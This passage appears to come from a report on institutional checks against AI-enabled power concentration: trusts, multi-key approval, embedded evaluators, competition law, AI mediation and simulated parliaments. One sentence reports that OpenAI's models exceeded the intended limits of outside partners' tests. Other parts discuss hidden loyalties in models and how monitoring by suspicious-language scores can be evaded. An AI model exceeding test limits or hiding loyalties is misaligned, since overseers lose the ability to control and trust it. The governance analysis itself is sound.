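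Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose a majority of the company's directors. Its trustees own no shares in Anthropic and select their own successors. This makes them less dependent on investors, but it also means that nobody outside the Trust elects them. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the Trust without its consent. The Trust has never publicly tried to remove a chief executive, so nobody knows whether Anthropic's staff would accept such a decision.

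### A government-led project

In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI as capable as people. A single project might better protect its models from foreign spies, and could spend longer on safety because it would have no domestic competitor to beat. Forethought advises governments to avoid this approach unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. If one project were far ahead, nobody outside it would have comparable AI to check its systems for hidden loyalties.

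If the government set up such a project, Congress could require a divided board, an outside audit and an expiry date. The board would have the weakest legal protection of the three. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that Congress can't appoint officials who exercise executive power, and *Slaughter* would probably let a president dismiss the board's members. Auditors who report to Congress, like those at the GAO, would be legally safer, but they couldn't give the project orders.

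An expiry date would be easier to enforce. The Constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time. If Congress funded an AI project on the same terms, the project would run out of money unless both chambers voted to renew it, and the president couldn't veto a refusal to renew. The law would also have to specify who would take charge of the trained models when the money ran out.

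Allies could also share control over powerful AI. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Britain and the United States promised not to use atomic weapons against anyone else without each other's consent, and Britain gave its consent in July 1945. A year later, Congress passed a law that ended most nuclear cooperation between the two countries.

### Competition law and public computing

Competition law can help keep several strong developers in business, so that no company head controls the only leading model. Authorities can block mergers and prohibit contracts that shut rivals out. In September 2025, a federal judge barred Google from making exclusive distribution deals for its search engine and its Gemini app. That order came almost five years after the government sued, a long time in AI. Competition law can also obstruct cooperation on safety, because developers that agree with each other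 to delay their models may be illegally restraining trade.

Publicly owned computing gives researchers and public bodies an alternative to companies' systems. In September 2025, Swiss public institutions released Apertus, a language model with openly documented code and training data. They trained it on a national supercomputer with about 10,000 advanced chips, at a time when xAI had about 200,000 in Memphis. A public computer of that size can't produce models that compete with the best commercial ones. But people can gain the expertise to challenge a company's claims by working with it, and a court could run its own software on it without depending on a company that may later appear before its judges.

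### The four-actor scheme

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes a scheme for combining such measures. It treats some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, because the other actors have to respond to these systems' decisions and can't easily bypass them. It doesn't claim that AI is conscious or should be a legal person. Any of the four actors can hold five kinds of power: economic power, control over information, influence over how people interpret it, recognised authority and physical force.

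The scheme lists ways in which each actor can check the others. People can refuse to use an AI system, a state can ban it or switch it off, and a company controls its development. Parra-Orlandoni and her co-authors cite Madison and combine central and local measures to keep the four actors in balance. The central measures include an oversight body that can demand evidence and a ban on AI deciding matters such as criminal sentences. The local ones include letting communities veto AI in their area and making approvals expire. They also warn of "governance theater", in which committees multiply and decisions stall.

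The scheme helps find dependence that builds up across many products, which impact assessments of single products can miss. Treating AI as a separate actor is less helpful when a company controls the system, because it draws attention away from executives whom a court could hold responsible. The list of checks is also too broad. It counts AI outpacing regulation and spreading misinformation as checks on the state, though neither stops, reverses or punishes an abuse of power.

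### A chief executive and an unreleased model

Suppose the head of a frontier AI developer wants damaging information about senators who are drafting a law she dislikes. She asks two loyal engineers for a private copy of an unreleased model that won't refuse her requests.

1. The engineers can't provide the copy by themselves, because opening the model takes three of five keyholders. Two keyholders would do what she asks, but the others report to the board, and they refuse when she won't explain what the copy is for.
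2. She turns to the ordinary internal version, which follows the law and won't break into the senators' email. It does agree to compile their finances, friendships and past statements from public records, which is legal.
3. The company logs her sessions. She tells her security chief to delete the logs, but the system has already sent a copy to the embedded evaluators.
4. On terms like METR's at Anthropic, the evaluators could investigate and publish what they found. On terms like those OpenAI agreed in November, her sessions would probably fall outside their assignments.
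5. The board orders her to stop. If most of the staff threaten to leave with her, as OpenAI's did with Altman, the board may have to back down.
6. The senators read the evaluators' report and call a hearing, although she may already have used the information against them.

The keyholders are the only people in this case who act before any harm occurs, but they can't stop uses that need no special permission. The logs and evaluators cover those uses, as long as she can't dismiss the evaluators or cut off their copy of the logs. If a second developer had an equally capable model, the senators' staff could use it to see what she might find and prepare a response.

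### AI tools for courts and legislatures

Overseers can also use AI to keep up with the institutions they are supposed to check. In 2015 the Italian senator Roberto Calderoli used software to generate about 82 million amendments to a constitutional reform. The Senate has since adopted software that groups similar amendments. In Germany, the higher regional court in Stuttgart uses an AI assistant to sort thousands of similar lawsuits over diesel emissions.

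Journalists and citizens can use similar tools. The California newsroom CalMatters runs a database that transcribes legislative hearings and links votes to donations. In 2024, reporters used it to show that Democratic legislators voted "no" less than 1% of the time on average, and often let bills fail by not voting.

These tools help people notice problems, sometimes sooner. They don't give anyone new authority, so a legislature that finds an abuse still needs the votes to stop it.

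### Citizens' assemblies and the Habermas Machine

Elected politicians may be reluctant to limit AI that helps their own party. A citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen members of the public hear evidence and make recommendations, avoids some of this conflict of interest. Lobbyists can't cultivate the members years in advance, because nobody knows who they will be. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, and voters removed the ban in a 2018 referendum. But governments can ignore an assembly's recommendations. President Emmanuel Macron rejected or weakened many proposals from France's 2019–20 climate convention.

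Assemblies are slow and expensive, so researchers at Google DeepMind tested whether AI could do some of a mediator's work. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues described their system in *Science* in 2024. It is called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how people reach agreement through reasoned discussion.

Small groups of British participants each wrote down their opinions on a political question. An AI system drafted several statements for the group, predicted how each member would rank them, and chose the one with the best overall support. Members then criticised the statement and the system revised it. Across the experiments, which involved more than 5,700 people, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Agreement within groups also rose by about eight percentage points on average.

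The human mediators were other participants rather than professionals, and the system didn't check facts. Participants wrote to the system instead of talking to each other, so the experiment left out much of what happens in an assembly. Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch later surveyed 1,850 people in Germany and found that respondents were less willing to join a deliberation run by AI than one run by people. If many citizens avoid assemblies with an AI mediator, those assemblies could become less representative.

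### A simulated parliament

Srinivasan and Patapati (2025), in *Democracy-in-Silico*, used AI agents to test how institutions affect attempts to hold on to power. They gave 17 agents troubled life stories and roles: ten citizens, four legislators, a prime minister, a journalist and a mediator. The agents went through ten legislative sessions, with a 40% budget shortfall in the fourth and a water shortage in the ninth.

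The researchers scored the agents' speeches and bills for language such as calls to silence the opposition or bypass the legislature. With weak rules and open debate, the score averaged 1.85. Adding a charter that told agents to protect minorities and put public welfare first reduced it to 0.92, and adding an AI mediator reduced it further to 0.45. The number of policies enacted rose from two to nine.

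The charter was part of the agents' instructions, so the experiment partly shows that agents speak more considerately when told to. The score measures suspicious language, which a skilful plotter would avoid. Srinivasan and Patapati ran each set-up only a few times and reported no results for the mediator without the charter, so their results don't isolate the effect of mediation. The simulation is inexpensive and can generate ideas for experiments with people, but it provides little evidence about how a real parliament would behave.

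### Does AI destroy institutions?

The law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey expect AI to damage the institutions it is meant to help. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, they argue that AI erodes expertise, short-circuits decision-making and isolates people from one another. Courts, universities and the press work because the people in them develop skills, argue and take responsibility for their decisions.

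In *Rewiring Democracy* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that people can use AI either to concentrate power or to distribute it, and they want publicly developed AI as an alternative to companies' models. The political theorist Danielle Allen, who advocates "power-sharing liberalism", wants governments to prevent harm and also to steer AI towards helping people take part in political and economic decisions.

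DOGE's use of ChatGPT to cancel grants without reading the applications fits Hartzog and Silbey's argument well. Their claim is too sweeping to fit the Stuttgart court, where software sorts the files and judges still decide the cases. AI does the most damage where it replaces the person who had to listen, think and give reasons. Their concern about expertise is harder to answer. If a legislature lets AI summarise every bill, in ten years it may have no staff who can spot a bad summary. It could reduce this risk by having staff read a random sample of bills without AI.

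### Comparing the designs

The table shortens the four conditions of a working check to knowledge, authority, time and obedience.

| Design | Main threat | Conditions it helps meet | Who must act | Main cost | Status in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval by several people | One person using a dangerous capability alone | Authority, time | Companies and agencies | Delays and wrongly refused requests | Proposed for AI, used for other critical systems |
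| Several suppliers | Hidden loyalty in one company's AI | Knowledge, time | Government buyers | Higher prices, uneven quality | Proposed for military AI |
| Internal limits and loyalty tests | Executives misusing or altering models | Knowledge, time | Developers | Slower research | Partly adopted |
| Published behaviour rules | AI that obeys unlawful orders | Knowledge, obedience | Developers | Low | Adopted for general models |
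| Embedded evaluators | Misconduct that managers conceal | Knowledge | Developers and evaluators | Confidentiality and security risks | Early voluntary schemes |
| Boards and trusts | A chief executive who ignores the company's mission | Authority | Companies, investors, state officials | Slower decisions | Adopted |
| Safeguards for a government-led project | Officials with the only leading model | Knowledge, authority | Legislature and president | Less continuity | Proposed |
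| Competition law | One dominant company | Authority | Regulators and courts | Years of litigation | Existing law |
| Public computing | Dependence on companies | Knowledge | Governments | Very expensive at the frontier | Small systems |
| AI tools for overseers | Abuses hidden in large amounts of material | Knowledge, time | Courts, legislatures, journalists | Errors and lost skills | Early use |
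| Citizens' assemblies | Rules that favour insiders | Knowledge | Legislatures | Time and money | Advisory |

Of these designs, only published behaviour rules help much with obedience, and only if the model follows them. The other designs still need someone to carry out the decision of a board, judge or keyholder.

### Wide access against security

Giving more people access to a powerful model makes it harder for one person to monopolise, but easier for criminals or foreign governments to steal. If 20 organisations each held a copy, and each had an independent 1% chance of having it stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be about 18%. Outside testing also carries risks. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had gone beyond the intended limits of tests run by two outside partners.

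Forethought proposes deciding who gets access separately for each AI capability. Several government bodies would oversee AI for weapons research, but few people would use it. People who protect critical systems would get hacking capabilities first, while a much wider group could use AI for planning and strategy. Forethought strongly advises against leaving any dangerous capability with a single actor.

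Overseers don't always need their own copy of a model. METR's researchers use Anthropic's laptops and tools, so they can examine its models without taking copies. Giving a congressional committee or court expert similar access would add much less risk than sending each a copy.

### When divided control blocks action

From 1652, a single member of Poland's parliament could end a session and cancel its decisions. Foreign powers bribed members to use this veto, and the country struggled to reform its army and finances. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided its territory between 1772 and 1795. Anyone whose approval is necessary for an AI system could attract similar pressure, and a rule requiring unanimity lets an attacker block a decision by winning over one person.

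A voting rule such as three of five reduces this danger. Designers can also make it easier to stop a system than to start it, so that one authorised person can pause a risky training run but several must agree to resume. This works badly for AI that controls a power grid or a hospital's drug supply, because stopping it could kill people. Those services need a backup before anyone gets the power to switch the AI off.

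A fast cyberattack might not leave time to gather three keyholders. The rules could then let one official use the restricted model alone for, say, six hours, while the other keyholders received each command as she gave it. Her access would end after that unless they voted to extend it, much as the emergency powers Ackerman proposes lapse unless a legislature renews them.
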